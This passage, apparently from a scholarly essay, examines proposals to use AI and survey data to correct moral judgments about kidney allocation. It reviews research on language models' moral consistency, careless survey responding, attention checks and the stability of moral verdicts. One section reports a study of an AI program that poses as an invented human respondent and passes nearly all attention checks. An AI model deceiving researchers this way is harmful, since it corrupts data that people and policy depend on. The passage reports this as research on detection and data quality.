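Savulescu and colleagues begin from Rawls's competent judge but accept that few survey respondents come close to being one, so they screen the answers rather than the people. At this first stage, researchers look for results that stay the same when the order, wording or presentation of the cases changes. They also make sure that respondents understand the relevant facts and have plenty of time to reflect, and that the sample represents the whole population. Savulescu and colleagues call preferences that pass this screening "laundered".

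Savulescu and colleagues would also use people's behavior to correct what they say in surveys. Fewer than 45% of pregnant women surveyed say that they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that survey data that clearly conflict with behavior are a limited basis for policy. They suggest measuring the gap in small studies and using it to adjust the results of large ones.

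This seems the weakest part of the screening. Behavior shows what people do when they have something at stake, and Rawls wanted to exclude the judgments of people who stand to gain. For example, the same article describes a survey about driverless cars in which 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives in a crash. But when they rated how willing they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100, they gave 50 to a car that would protect them and their family and only 19 to one that would sacrifice them. Correcting the first answer using the second would replace a moral judgment with a selfish one.

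At the second stage, deliberators compare the public's laundered preferences with moral theories and principles to find out whether those preferences respond to plausible moral reasons. They are supposed to set aside their own intuitions about the cases. The deliberators can include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public. Citizens' juries can discuss the question before the policymakers do.

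A panel choosing which theories to use could take the principles most widely shared in the population, which would make the result more legitimate. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, because popular principles can be harmful, though they want some balance between the two criteria. Their illustration uses Kantianism, which forbids trading off one person's rights for others' benefit; utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being; and contractualism, which asks what people would choose if they did not know which person in the case they would be.

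Unlike a person seeking ordinary reflective equilibrium, the panel leaves the theories as they are and counts how many of them support a preference. The more that do, the stronger its claim to shape policy. The reasoning is that more people can accept a policy which several theories support, and that nobody knows which theory is correct. Two rules follow:

- Dismiss a policy if it neither reflects what people generally think nor fits most reasonable theories.
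- Dismiss a preference if all or even most reasonable theories reject it, however many people share it.

In their example of driverless cars, these rules keep the preference for saving more people and remove the preference for saving women over men. But they say they have no "ready recipe" for cases where some theories support a fairly widespread preference and others don't.

The hospital's choice is probably one of those cases. B would gain four more years of life, which a utilitarian would count in B's favor. Someone who thinks both patients have an equal claim might put A first for having waited four years longer, or might toss a coin. The careful respondents were divided too. So the procedure would remove the votes that counted A's religion against A, which hardly anyone defends, but it would leave the original disagreement unresolved.

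For these cases, Savulescu and colleagues suggest that the panel could give more weight to theories that better capture the public's views. But a popular preference would then add weight to the theories that support it, and those theories would in turn support the preference, which is the double counting Daniels warned about. The result could also depend on how the panel lists the theories, since counting two versions of utilitarianism separately would give B another vote.

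### Who corrects, and by what standard

| | Artificial Improved Democracy | Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who corrects | Researchers, using a statistical model | Researchers who screen the data, then a panel |
| Standard | What people say should count, and what they would say if informed and not confused | Support from several moral theories |
| Where moral theory enters | When ethicists add features to the list, and in the requirement of impartiality | In the choice and interpretation of theories, and sometimes during screening |
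| Result | A prediction of each person's corrected verdict | A recommended policy |
| A prejudice that most people openly defend | Stays, unless researchers exclude it on other grounds | Goes, if most theories reject it |

The last row shows the most important difference. If most people in a country thought religion should affect who gets a kidney, Artificial Improved Democracy would list religion as a relevant feature, based on its surveys, while the panel in the other procedure would exclude it. This is an advantage of using moral theory, but the panel could also reject other public beliefs, and its members will mostly be people the public did not choose.

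The panel at least does this openly. Savulescu and colleagues add that researchers would already exclude some preferences during laundering because they so obviously fail the test of moral theory. They leave open whether a preference against saving disabled people should be excluded at that stage or reach the panel. A hospital would do better to keep the stages separate, because if an analyst deletes the 60 prejudiced votes while cleaning the data, the panel will never know that anyone was overruled.

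### Whether AI can do the correcting

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are hopeful about AI because they think a computer does not forget facts, get lost in complicated cases or lose its temper. But a program that corrects someone's judgment also needs a good model of how that person judges, and researchers have since found several ways the available models fall short.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024. They asked participants to imagine serving on a hospital committee and to say which features of patients should matter. The participants then chose between patients in three pairs, explaining their reasoning as they went. The researchers built the first pair around features that the participant had called relevant. Everyone saw the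 same second and third pairs, which came from an earlier study in which many people changed their answers when shown the same pair again. The interviewees split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on these two pairs.

Half of the participants used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. One said that having any dependents mattered, but that having two instead of one did not. A model with a single weight per dependent has to treat the step from one dependent to two as being as important as the step from none to one, so it will mispredict this person's choices however much data it has. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A better model could include rules like these, but researchers would first have to discover that people use them, which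 is hard to do from a list of choices.

Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should be irrelevant, then started using them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". This is a problem for the plan to hide whatever people reject, because hiding working hours based on the first answer would have removed something the participant considered relevant after more thought.

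The interviews also give the proposal some support. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys. A few worried about their own biases, such as favoring parents because they were parents themselves, and hoped AI would be more objective. These people wanted the kind of correction that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose. But 17 participants urged caution, and several said a human should make the final decision. Interviews with 20 people can show that some people think in these ways, but not how many do. The reasons participants gave may also differ from what actually influenced them.

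A language model can follow an argument and handle exceptions, which may make it a better candidate than a weighted sum, but Dickerson and colleagues found that language models gave firm answers where people hesitated or disagreed. The researchers put the same 14 cases to each model 60 times, with each case describing two patients by age, drinking and number of dependents. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.3% among eight language models.

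One could object that this compares a crowd with a single respondent, who has no reason to disagree with themselves. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly, so the spread of its answers is what matters. Their other test avoids the objection by measuring whether a respondent hesitates over a single case. When respondents could flip a coin instead of choosing, people regularly did so and the models rarely did. Changing the option to "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference.

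Training helped only partly. After the researchers tuned four models on people's choices, including their coin flips, the models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The models were also poor at imitating individuals. Given 20 of a person's earlier choices as examples, GPT-4o predicted 57% of that person's other choices, compared with 61% without the examples. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 82%.

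That comparison favors the original proposal, which uses a model fitted to each person instead of a chatbot. The 20 choices clearly contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. A fitted model can also give A a 55% chance, which preserves some of the person's doubt. The language models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same exaggeration in dilemmas about driverless cars, where larger models agree closely with people's average preferences but express them almost deterministically.

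The errors are also systematic. Dickerson and colleagues found that in cases that divided people, language models gave more weight to years of life gained, while people cared more about waiting time. A hospital that used one of these models to decide between A and B would probably favor B before correcting anything. Another model might have a different bias. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compared how two models from Google's Gemma family ranked the characters in the driverless-car dilemmas. The correlation between their rankings was 0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

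A corrector should at least be consistent, and Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether language models are. They wrote four scenarios, one of which concerns lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three appealing to moral duties, three to consequences and three to character. They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three open models. With help from AI agents and human annotators, they translated the 108 answers into formal logic. They then looked for contradictions between answers the same model gave to the same scenario under the same moral approach.

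Their headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from a single combination, the dementia scenario with prompts about duty, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Over the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. Prompts about duty produced 9 of these conflicts, prompts about consequences 7, and prompts about character 3.

Even 18% may be too high. The prompts were meant to differ only in phrasing, but one said that lying to the mother violates a universal duty and asked whether this was morally correct, while another asked the same about telling her the truth. A sensible person could answer these differently. Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. One of a model's answers was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and another was that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this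 pair as a conflict, but most people would think the two answers make the same point.

The three models are also small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and their failures may not carry over to the strongest systems. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 language models choose between tasks that they then had to perform, and found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. Those preferences were about work, not moral verdicts, but they suggest that inconsistency may shrink as models improve. The overconfidence that Dickerson and colleagues found may persist, since a model can be both consistent and overconfident if it always gives the kidney to B. In the task-choice experiments, more capable models also had stronger preferences.

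## Survey evidence on careless answers and attention checks

Both procedures start from answers to survey questions, but some respondents have not read the questions. Psychologists call this careless responding. Pölzler's *Insufficient Effort Responding in Experimental Philosophy* divides answering properly into five steps: reading the question, working out what it means, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and picking the response that matches it. Careless respondents skip steps they could have completed. Someone who reads the word "remission" but misunderstands it is not careless, and an attention check will not identify that person.

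### How researchers find careless respondents

Pölzler's review and a guide by Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, cover the main methods.

| Method | What counts as a warning sign | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed item | Ignoring "please select slightly agree" | People who skim can still spot it, and regular survey takers learn to look for it |
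| Absurd item | Agreeing with "I have never brushed my teeth" | Some people agree as a joke, or read an absurd claim as exaggeration |
| Instructional manipulation check | Missing an odd request buried in the instructions, such as to click the page title | It also catches people who skip long instructions but read the questions |
| Response time | Finishing a page in under two seconds per item | Careless people can leave the page open while they do something else |
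| Run of identical answers | Giving the same answer to half the items in a row | It misses people who click at random or alternate between two answers |
| Contradictory pair | Agreeing with both "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" | Some pairs turn out to be compatible |
| Repeated item | Answering the same question differently | It misses people who press the same button every time, and catches people who are torn |
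| Open text | Writing something irrelevant, copied or nonsensical | A language model can write a good answer |

People who are familiar with attention checks can be much more likely to pass them. Pölzler cites experiments in which 5% of crowdworkers failed an attention check that 61% of students failed. When the check had an unusual structure, about 75% of the crowdworkers failed. They may have done well on the ordinary check only because they had seen many like it.

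The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. Some researchers flag anyone who responds much faster than the sample's average, but if many people in the sample rush, the average itself is too fast. Pölzler prefers a limit based on reading speed, such as half the 300 words a minute that an average student reads. He also suggests flagging people who fail about a quarter of the attention checks, because nobody concentrates all the time.

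Different methods often identify different people as careless. Brühlmann, Petralito and colleagues (2020), in *The quality of data collected online*, gave 394 American crowdworkers a survey with both an absurd item and an instructed item. Of the 136 people who failed at least one, only 52 failed both. Long runs of identical answers came from 25 people, 18 of whom gave the same answer to all 44 questions in a personality test. Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, explain that researchers need several methods because careless people can answer far too consistently as well as too erratically. A test for erratic answers will miss someone who gives the same answer every time.

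### How common careless answers are

*Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (Shamon and Berning 2020) lists studies with attention-check failure rates from 3.5% to 78%. Several of the lowest estimates come from tests that can detect only one form of carelessness, and some of the highest come from treating a single failed check as proof of carelessness. Pölzler thinks that about 10% is typical for surveys. Bowling and colleagues give a similar range of 5% to 15%, and add that far more people are careless for part of a survey.

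Samples from crowdsourcing sites, where people do small online tasks for pay, often have higher rates of careless answers. The best known of these sites is Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and a competitor, Prolific, screens its members more. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) recruited from both sites for *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*. Kay (2025) tested workers with good records separately in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*.

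| Study | Respondents | Grounds for flagging | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brühlmann and colleagues | 394 on FigureEight | Statistical grouping based on eight measures | 46% |
| Zorowitz and colleagues | 186 on MTurk | Endorsing at least one absurd item | 27% |
| Zorowitz and colleagues | 200 on Prolific | Endorsing at least one absurd item | 18% |
| Kay | 400 on MTurk | Speed, long runs or failed instructed items | 47% |
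| Kay | 600 on MTurk with good records | Speed, long runs or failed instructed items | 61% |

Brühlmann and colleagues' figure of 46% is probably too high, because failing either attention check or writing a poor answer to the open question was enough to count someone as careless. Kay's figures are more worrying, because workers with good records did worse than the rest. Kay suspects that many of these workers always answer carelessly and that the people who hire them rarely reject their work. By comparison, the attention check in Keswani and colleagues' kidney survey removed 13% of participants.

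Pölzler asked whether experimental philosophers, who survey the public about philosophical questions, have the same problem. Their studies are often short, which should help, but the questions can be hard. In one of his own studies, people judged simple moral sentences for about five minutes. When told to pick the field farthest to the left, 18% picked another one. 48% finished the study too quickly to have read everything carefully. Colleagues also sent him figures from their recent work. In one study, 18% of participants failed at least one of two simple questions about the story they had just read, and in another about 10% did. He calls this evidence anecdotal, which is fair, but it doesn't suggest that people read moral questions more carefully than other ones.

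### Random answers to a forced choice

Suppose that a share $c$ of respondents choose between two patients at random, and the rest pay attention. If $t$ is the share of attentive respondents who choose Patient A, the survey will show

$$\text{observed share} = (1-c)\,t + 0.5\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\text{observed share} - 0.5\,c}{1-c}.$$

Suppose 62% of respondents chose A, 20% answered at random, and half of the random answers went to A. Those random answers account for 10 of the 62 percentage points. The other 52 points came from the 80% who paid attention, so the share of attentive respondents who chose A is 52/80, or 65%.

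Random answers pull the result towards 50% but don't change which patient most respondents choose, except by chance in a small sample. The correction doesn't require a precise estimate of $c$. With 10% random answers the true share would be 63%, and with 40% it would be 70%. A hospital that only wants to know which patient most people prefer can tolerate many random answers. A hospital that wants to measure how strongly a feature affects people's choices needs the correction more. If attentive respondents choose non-drinkers 20 points more often than drinkers, a survey with 20% random answers will show a gap of only 16 points.

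The distortion is worst for rare verdicts. If 2% of attentive people would give the kidney to a particular patient, the same survey will show almost 12% choosing that patient, and most of those answers will be careless.

The formula assumes that careless people split evenly. If the survey puts each patient on a random side of the screen, they will, even if every careless person always clicks on the left. But if A is always on the left and every careless person clicks there, all 20 points go to A, and the true share is 52.5% instead of 65%. The corrected figure also describes only the people who paid attention. To apply it to the public, the hospital has to assume that the careless respondents would have chosen similarly if they had read the question.

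### A moral result that shrank

Some surveys have found that a large share of Americans think political violence is justified. In *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) argue that much of this support comes from people who were not engaging with the question. A common question asks how justified it is for the respondent's own party to use violence, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers count every answer except "not at all" as support. Someone who answers at random will therefore seem to support violence 80% of the time, so 0.8 replaces 0.5 in the formula. If nobody supported violence and 31% of people answered at random, the survey would still show about 25% support (0.31 × 0.8).

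The 31% comes from the first of Westwood and colleagues' four experiments, which had 4,904 participants in all. People read about a specific act of violence and then had to name the state where it happened. Those who couldn't name it expressed more support for violence. The researchers also used a scale with a neutral midpoint and asked about particular acts, such as an assault. According to the Polarization Research Lab's summary of the published study, their median estimate of support was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier surveys.

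Careless answers explain only part of that drop, because the new questions were also clearer. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes follow-up interviews in which an AI system questioned people who had said yes to a question about political force. Most had misunderstood it. Some took "force" to mean legal pressure, and others were thinking of historical struggles abroad. These people may have been paying full attention, in which case excluding careless respondents would not have removed their answers. The interviews may have influenced opinions as well as clarifying them, but they suggest that a hospital should test its wording before excluding respondents.

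Deleting everyone who fails a check can itself create bias. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, point out that checks misclassify some respondents and that exclusion changes the mix of people in the sample. Some of the 31% may have read the story but forgotten the state. They propose instead an adjustment that allows for errors in the check and gives a range for the true level of support. Their reanalysis of earlier surveys still finds less support for violence than the published figures showed.

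Other studies have produced mixed findings. Conway, O'Shea and colleagues (2019), in *Can carelessness be captured?*, studied attitudes towards unfamiliar social groups in three samples. Careless participants made more mistakes in a sorting task, but carelessness did not consistently predict their attitudes, so the researchers advise caution about removing people. *Why don't we care more about carelessness?* (2020), by contrast, reports that nearly a quarter of participants in one study showed signs of carelessness, and that excluding them changed the conclusions in ways that were hard to predict. Pölzler sensibly recommends fixing the exclusion rules before collecting data, letting everyone finish the survey, and reporting the results with and without the people who failed the attention checks.

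### How careless answers create correlations

Careless answers on rating scales can create relationships that do not exist, though many researchers assume they only add noise, which makes real relationships look weaker. Bowling and colleagues note that careless people, as a group, score close to the middle of a scale. If attentive people do too, the careless ones blend in. But if nearly all attentive people give low ratings, a careless person will seem to have unusual views on every such scale in the survey.

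For example, suppose people rate the acceptability of torture and of cheating an elderly patient, each from 0 to 100. Attentive people average 10 on both scales, with a standard deviation of 10, and their two ratings are unrelated. Another 20% of respondents click anywhere on each scale, so they average 50, with a standard deviation of about 29. The covariance between the two ratings then comes entirely from the gap between the groups:

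$$c(1-c) \times 40 \times 40 = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1600 = 256.$$

The variance of each rating is about 503, so the correlation is 256/503, or 0.51. A researcher might conclude that people who tolerate torture also tolerate cheating the elderly, although neither group shows this link. With 5% careless respondents, the correlation is still about 0.36. If attentive people averaged 50 on both scales, the correlation would be zero.

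Zorowitz and colleagues found this pattern in real data on psychiatric symptoms, which most people rarely report. On a questionnaire about hypomania, a state of unusually high energy and mood, the people they flagged as careless averaged 10.2 points and the others 3.9. Excluding the flagged participants reduced the share of the sample that reached the clinical threshold from 13% to 4%, close to the 5% expected in the general population. The flagged participants also did worse on a learning task, so symptoms seemed to go with poor performance until the researchers excluded those participants. A larger sample makes this kind of false correlation more likely to pass a test of statistical significance.

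*Careless Responding*, an article in Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science, reanalyzes data from three high-profile articles whose authors had screened their participants rigorously. Many of the published effects would have been larger without the screening, some dramatically. The article also reviews studies published in two leading journals that used paid online samples, and finds that most did little or no screening.

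Kay showed that careless answers can reverse the direction of a correlation. He gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Among 100 people on Prolific, the correlation between those two was −0.48, as expected. Among 400 people on MTurk it was +0.46, and 26 of the 27 pairs had a significant positive correlation. Kay's explanation is that many people stay in one part of the scale regardless of the statement, so someone who agrees with one statement tends to agree with its opposite. Random clicking cannot explain the positive correlations, because it would push them towards zero.

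Standard checks removed 47% of the sample, but two-thirds of the pairs were still positively correlated. Kay concludes that researchers cannot trust MTurk data at all. That seems right for ratings collected there in 2024, when he ran his studies, but he allows that much older samples may be better. Always clicking on the same side would do less damage in a forced choice with randomized sides, because it would add noise without creating a consistent preference between patients.

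### Answers written by machines

In November 2025 Sean Westwood, who led the study of political violence, published a test of an AI program that takes surveys by itself. The program answers as an invented person and keeps its answers consistent. It passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. The paper's abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), concludes that researchers can no longer assume that "a coherent response is a human response".

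Most of the checks in the table above depend on that assumption, because they treat following instructions, avoiding contradictions and writing sensible text as signs of an attentive person. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, published in 2026, likewise describes careful, coherent answers as no longer a reliable sign of good data.

Machine answers would also harm a moral survey more than random clicks would, because they lean in one direction, as Dickerson and colleagues found with years of life gained. Suppose 58% of attentive people choose A, as in the invented hospital survey, and a program always chooses B. If the program supplied 15% of the answers, A's share would fall just below half and B would get the kidney. Random answers could not reverse the result this way. Attention checks could make the problem worse. If 50 of 1,000 respondents are machines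 and the checks remove 150 careless people but no machines, the machines' share rises from 5% to about 6%.

It is disputed whether chatbots are answering online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a 2026 preprint by Andrew Gordon and colleagues, who looked for machine-written text in about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies. They flagged fewer than 1%, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged responses were mostly poor and inconsistent, while chatbots the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon therefore thinks the flagged responses came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades.

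Gordon works for Prolific, which funded the study and built the detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because the company has not released the tool. In the company's own test, the tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI programs and 124 completed by people. But those programs came from five known systems, and the tool might miss a program designed to avoid detection. The 1% is best read as the rate of machine answers that this tool can detect.

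Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make a different objection, that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel where the company checks devices, tracks members' behavior over time and looks for suspicious patterns across accounts. They say that Westwood never tested the latter and that he withheld the code others would need to check his results. Gordon is one of the five authors, and Rothschild has advised Prolific. Their point still seems sound, and it suggests that a hospital should look for protection in evidence about who holds the account, since the answers themselves no longer reveal much. It is uncertain how long that will work. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not be confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

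People who use chatbots for help may be a bigger problem than programs acting alone. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. They may not all have used a chatbot, but some of the answers obviously came from one. If a respondent asks a chatbot who should get the kidney and copies its reply, the hospital records the chatbot's verdict even though a real person took the survey.

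Many apparent bots are also human. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman says many are people in other countries who speak little English and take surveys for money. Consistent with this, when Kay asked his unscreened MTurk sample whether they were a large language model, 37% said yes and 27% answered "English".

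### Which checks depend on the moral verdict

A check is safest for moral data if a respondent's chance of passing does not depend on which verdict they give. Instructed items come closest to this. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* asked people about moral dilemmas, told them to move certain sliders to 0 or 100, and excluded three of 300 for failing to do so. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* excluded people who did not enter a requested digit or who finished in under 300 seconds. None of these rules uses people's answers about the dilemmas, and neither do checks on a person's account or device. Any of these checks could still change the balance of verdicts indirectly, for example if young people fail more often and also judge differently.

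Response time can reflect a person's moral views as well as their attention. Someone who believes that killing is always wrong may need only a moment for each dilemma, while someone who weighs consequences has to compare the outcomes. A limit based on how fast people can read is defensible, but a stricter one could exclude people because they apply a simple principle. Pölzler writes that the right threshold depends partly on which intuitions matter for philosophy, and that researchers who care only about reflective ones should be stricter. A cut-off chosen on those grounds reflects a view about which moral judgments should count, as well as whether participants paid attention.

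Runs of identical answers raise a similar difficulty. Someone who opposes all killing might rate 20 killings in a row as completely wrong, and a rule against long runs would exclude them for being consistent. When participants choose between two patients, researchers can avoid this by randomizing which patient appears on the left and looking for runs of clicks on the same side, rather than runs of votes for the younger patient. Checking whether people agree with two contradictory statements is fairly safe when the statements concern ordinary facts, but even some of Kay's pairs turned out to be compatible, since a person can like to play it safe and still find danger exciting. The risk is greater with moral statements, because a designer who treats "lying is wrong" and "lying to a murderer is right" as a contradiction will exclude people for allowing exceptions.

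Comprehension questions can catch careless respondents without judging their moral views if they ask what happened in the story rather than what follows from it morally. Brühlmann and colleagues scored open-text answers on relevance, length, use of complete sentences and how fully people answered. These criteria don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they favor people who write easily. A rater who marks down a religious reason as thoughtless is judging the opinion.

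The least suitable checks compare each person's answers with everyone else's. Brühlmann and colleagues tried one that flags anyone whose answers correlate negatively with the sample's average answers, and it flagged 19% of their sample. A negative correlation may be a reasonable sign of carelessness in a personality test, but in a moral survey this check would also flag an attentive person who disagrees with most people on most cases. Pölzler advises against treating unusual answers as careless because some people hold extreme views.

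## Repeated surveys: answers that change when the question does not

Researchers can avoid penalizing dissenters by comparing each person's answers only with that person's own earlier ones. Someone who disagrees with everybody about who should get a kidney can still give the same answer every time. Keswani and colleagues designed their kidney survey to make this comparison.

They invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session took around 22 minutes and included the same six cases. Of the 1,227 people who passed every attention check, only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The results describe those 404 people, who may be more conscientious than the people who dropped out.

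In the attention checks, people chose between a good candidate and a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. This is technically a moral choice, and someone who wanted to allocate kidneys by lottery could fail it, but almost any other principle favors the good candidate.

The six repeated cases varied in difficulty. Seven of the eight features favored one patient in the two easiest cases, while the features split four to four in the two hardest. In one of the hard cases, Patient B would gain 15 years of life and had four dependents, compared with 10 years and two dependents for Patient A. But A had waited nine years to B's seven and had committed no violent crimes, while B had committed two.

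### Two ways to measure stability

Suppose that two respondents, Maria and David, see the same case twice in each of five sessions and answer as follows:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | A, A | A, A | A, B | B, B | B, B |
| David | A, B | B, A | A, B | B, A | A, B |

Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of times a person gives their more common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten scores 0.8. Maria and David each picked A five times, so both score 0.5, the lowest possible value, even though Maria seems to have changed her mind in the third session and David seems unable to decide. Their scores are the same because the measure doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

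On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. These rates indicate more inconsistency than they seem to, because even someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer only about 38% of the time over ten showings. Whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one.

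Model stability measures whether a person's way of choosing has changed. The researchers fitted a choice model to each person's 60 choices from each session, then had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected the result for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

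If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. It is 1 when the models' predictions are identical and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

A person can be stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Someone who switches from favoring the patient who has waited longest to favoring the one who would gain the most years of life will have a different model, but will give the same answer as before whenever one patient is ahead on both. A person whose priorities never change can still keep reversing their answer to a case they consider a near tie.

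Sixty choices give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so the models fitted to two sessions will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. But this error shouldn't depend on how far apart the sessions are, and Keswani and colleagues found slightly less agreement between sessions that were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Some people's priorities seem to have shifted, though the average effect was small.

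Keswani and colleagues also argue that the changed answers were more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on cases that were difficult for them. This rules out random clicking as the main explanation, since a random clicker would change equally often on every case, but a fixed view combined with small random errors could still produce the pattern. Someone with a 95% chance of choosing A each time will answer the same case differently on two showings about 10% of the time. If the chance is 55%, the answers will differ about half the time. Close cases would therefore be less stable even if nobody's values changed.

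### Four kinds of respondent

The researchers divided people at the median on each measure, so "unstable" here means less stable than the typical participant.

| Answers | Model | People | What happened over the sessions | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one | Fatigue, or a view that was settling |
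| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They started with more features, then narrowed them down | Fatigue, or a view that was settling |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout | Careful weighing of close cases, or views not yet formed |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features and kept changing how much each one counted | Judging each case afresh, views not yet formed, or random answers |

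If people used fewer features because they were tired, the hospital should prefer their early answers, given when they were still considering everything. If they had worked out what mattered to them, it should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues think either explanation is possible.

There is a little evidence for fatigue. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and those with stable answers tended to rate more features as important than their choices suggested. Someone who had decided that dependents don't matter would presumably have rated them as unimportant. But the difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and people might care about a feature but use it only to break ties.

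The timing of the changes could better show whether they come from tiredness or a settled view. Tiredness should build up during a session and fade before the next one two days later, whereas a settled view should carry over. Boredom with the whole survey would also carry over, so timing could not distinguish it from a settled view.

The explanation is even less clear for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures. They answered faster than the 55 who had unstable answers but stable models, which suggests they deliberated less. They may also have treated each pair of patients as a separate problem, without wanting to apply the same priorities every time.

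### What instability does to prediction

Instability makes a person's moral judgment harder to model. When Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on one person's choices at a time, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's choices pooled together. The pooled model made more errors than the individual ones in every group, although the gap between the stable and unstable groups was only 5 points.

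No model could remove all of this error, because if someone picks A in 80% of showings, even the best possible prediction for that case will be wrong 20% of the time. But in three of the four tests, the individual models for the least stable group also became less accurate as more time passed after training. Pure noise would have kept the error rate high but level, so something about these people was changing, although it could have been their effort rather than their values.

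### Repeated surveys on other cases

Boerstler and colleagues had run a smaller version of the kidney survey in 2024. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong studied six dilemmas in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, such as the footbridge case that Singer discussed. They asked participants three times, about a week apart, to rate whether the person should do it, from 1 ("definitely") to 7 ("definitely not"). They changed the characters' names after the first survey to make the stories harder to recognize.

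| Study | People analyzed | Cases | How often answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Fewer than 50 | Divisive pairs of kidney patients | 10–18% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288, then 241 | Six sacrificial dilemmas | 14% crossed the midpoint, then 12% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | Six pairs of kidney patients | 6–20% |

In the dilemma study, 49% of ratings moved at least one point between the first two surveys. The 14% that crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of these changes were more than small shifts around the middle. The share that crossed the midpoint ranged from 8% in the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs to 20% in the one about someone who could divert poisonous gas.

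The kidney percentages measure how often people departed from their usual answer, while the dilemma percentages measure how often two answers differed. For any one person, the chance that two answers differ is between one and two times the chance that an answer departs from the usual one. The hardest kidney cases were therefore at least as unstable as the dilemmas, even though the sessions were closer together.

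*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as unstable as their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. Rehren had expected the verdicts to be less stable, since the dilemmas are meant to be difficult.

### Whether people had changed their minds

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether people had changed their verdicts for reasons, perhaps after thinking or talking about the cases. If so, the new verdicts should last. But people whose answers crossed the midpoint of the scale between the first and second surveys had about five times higher odds than others of crossing it again between the second and third. The researchers take this as evidence against reasoned changes.

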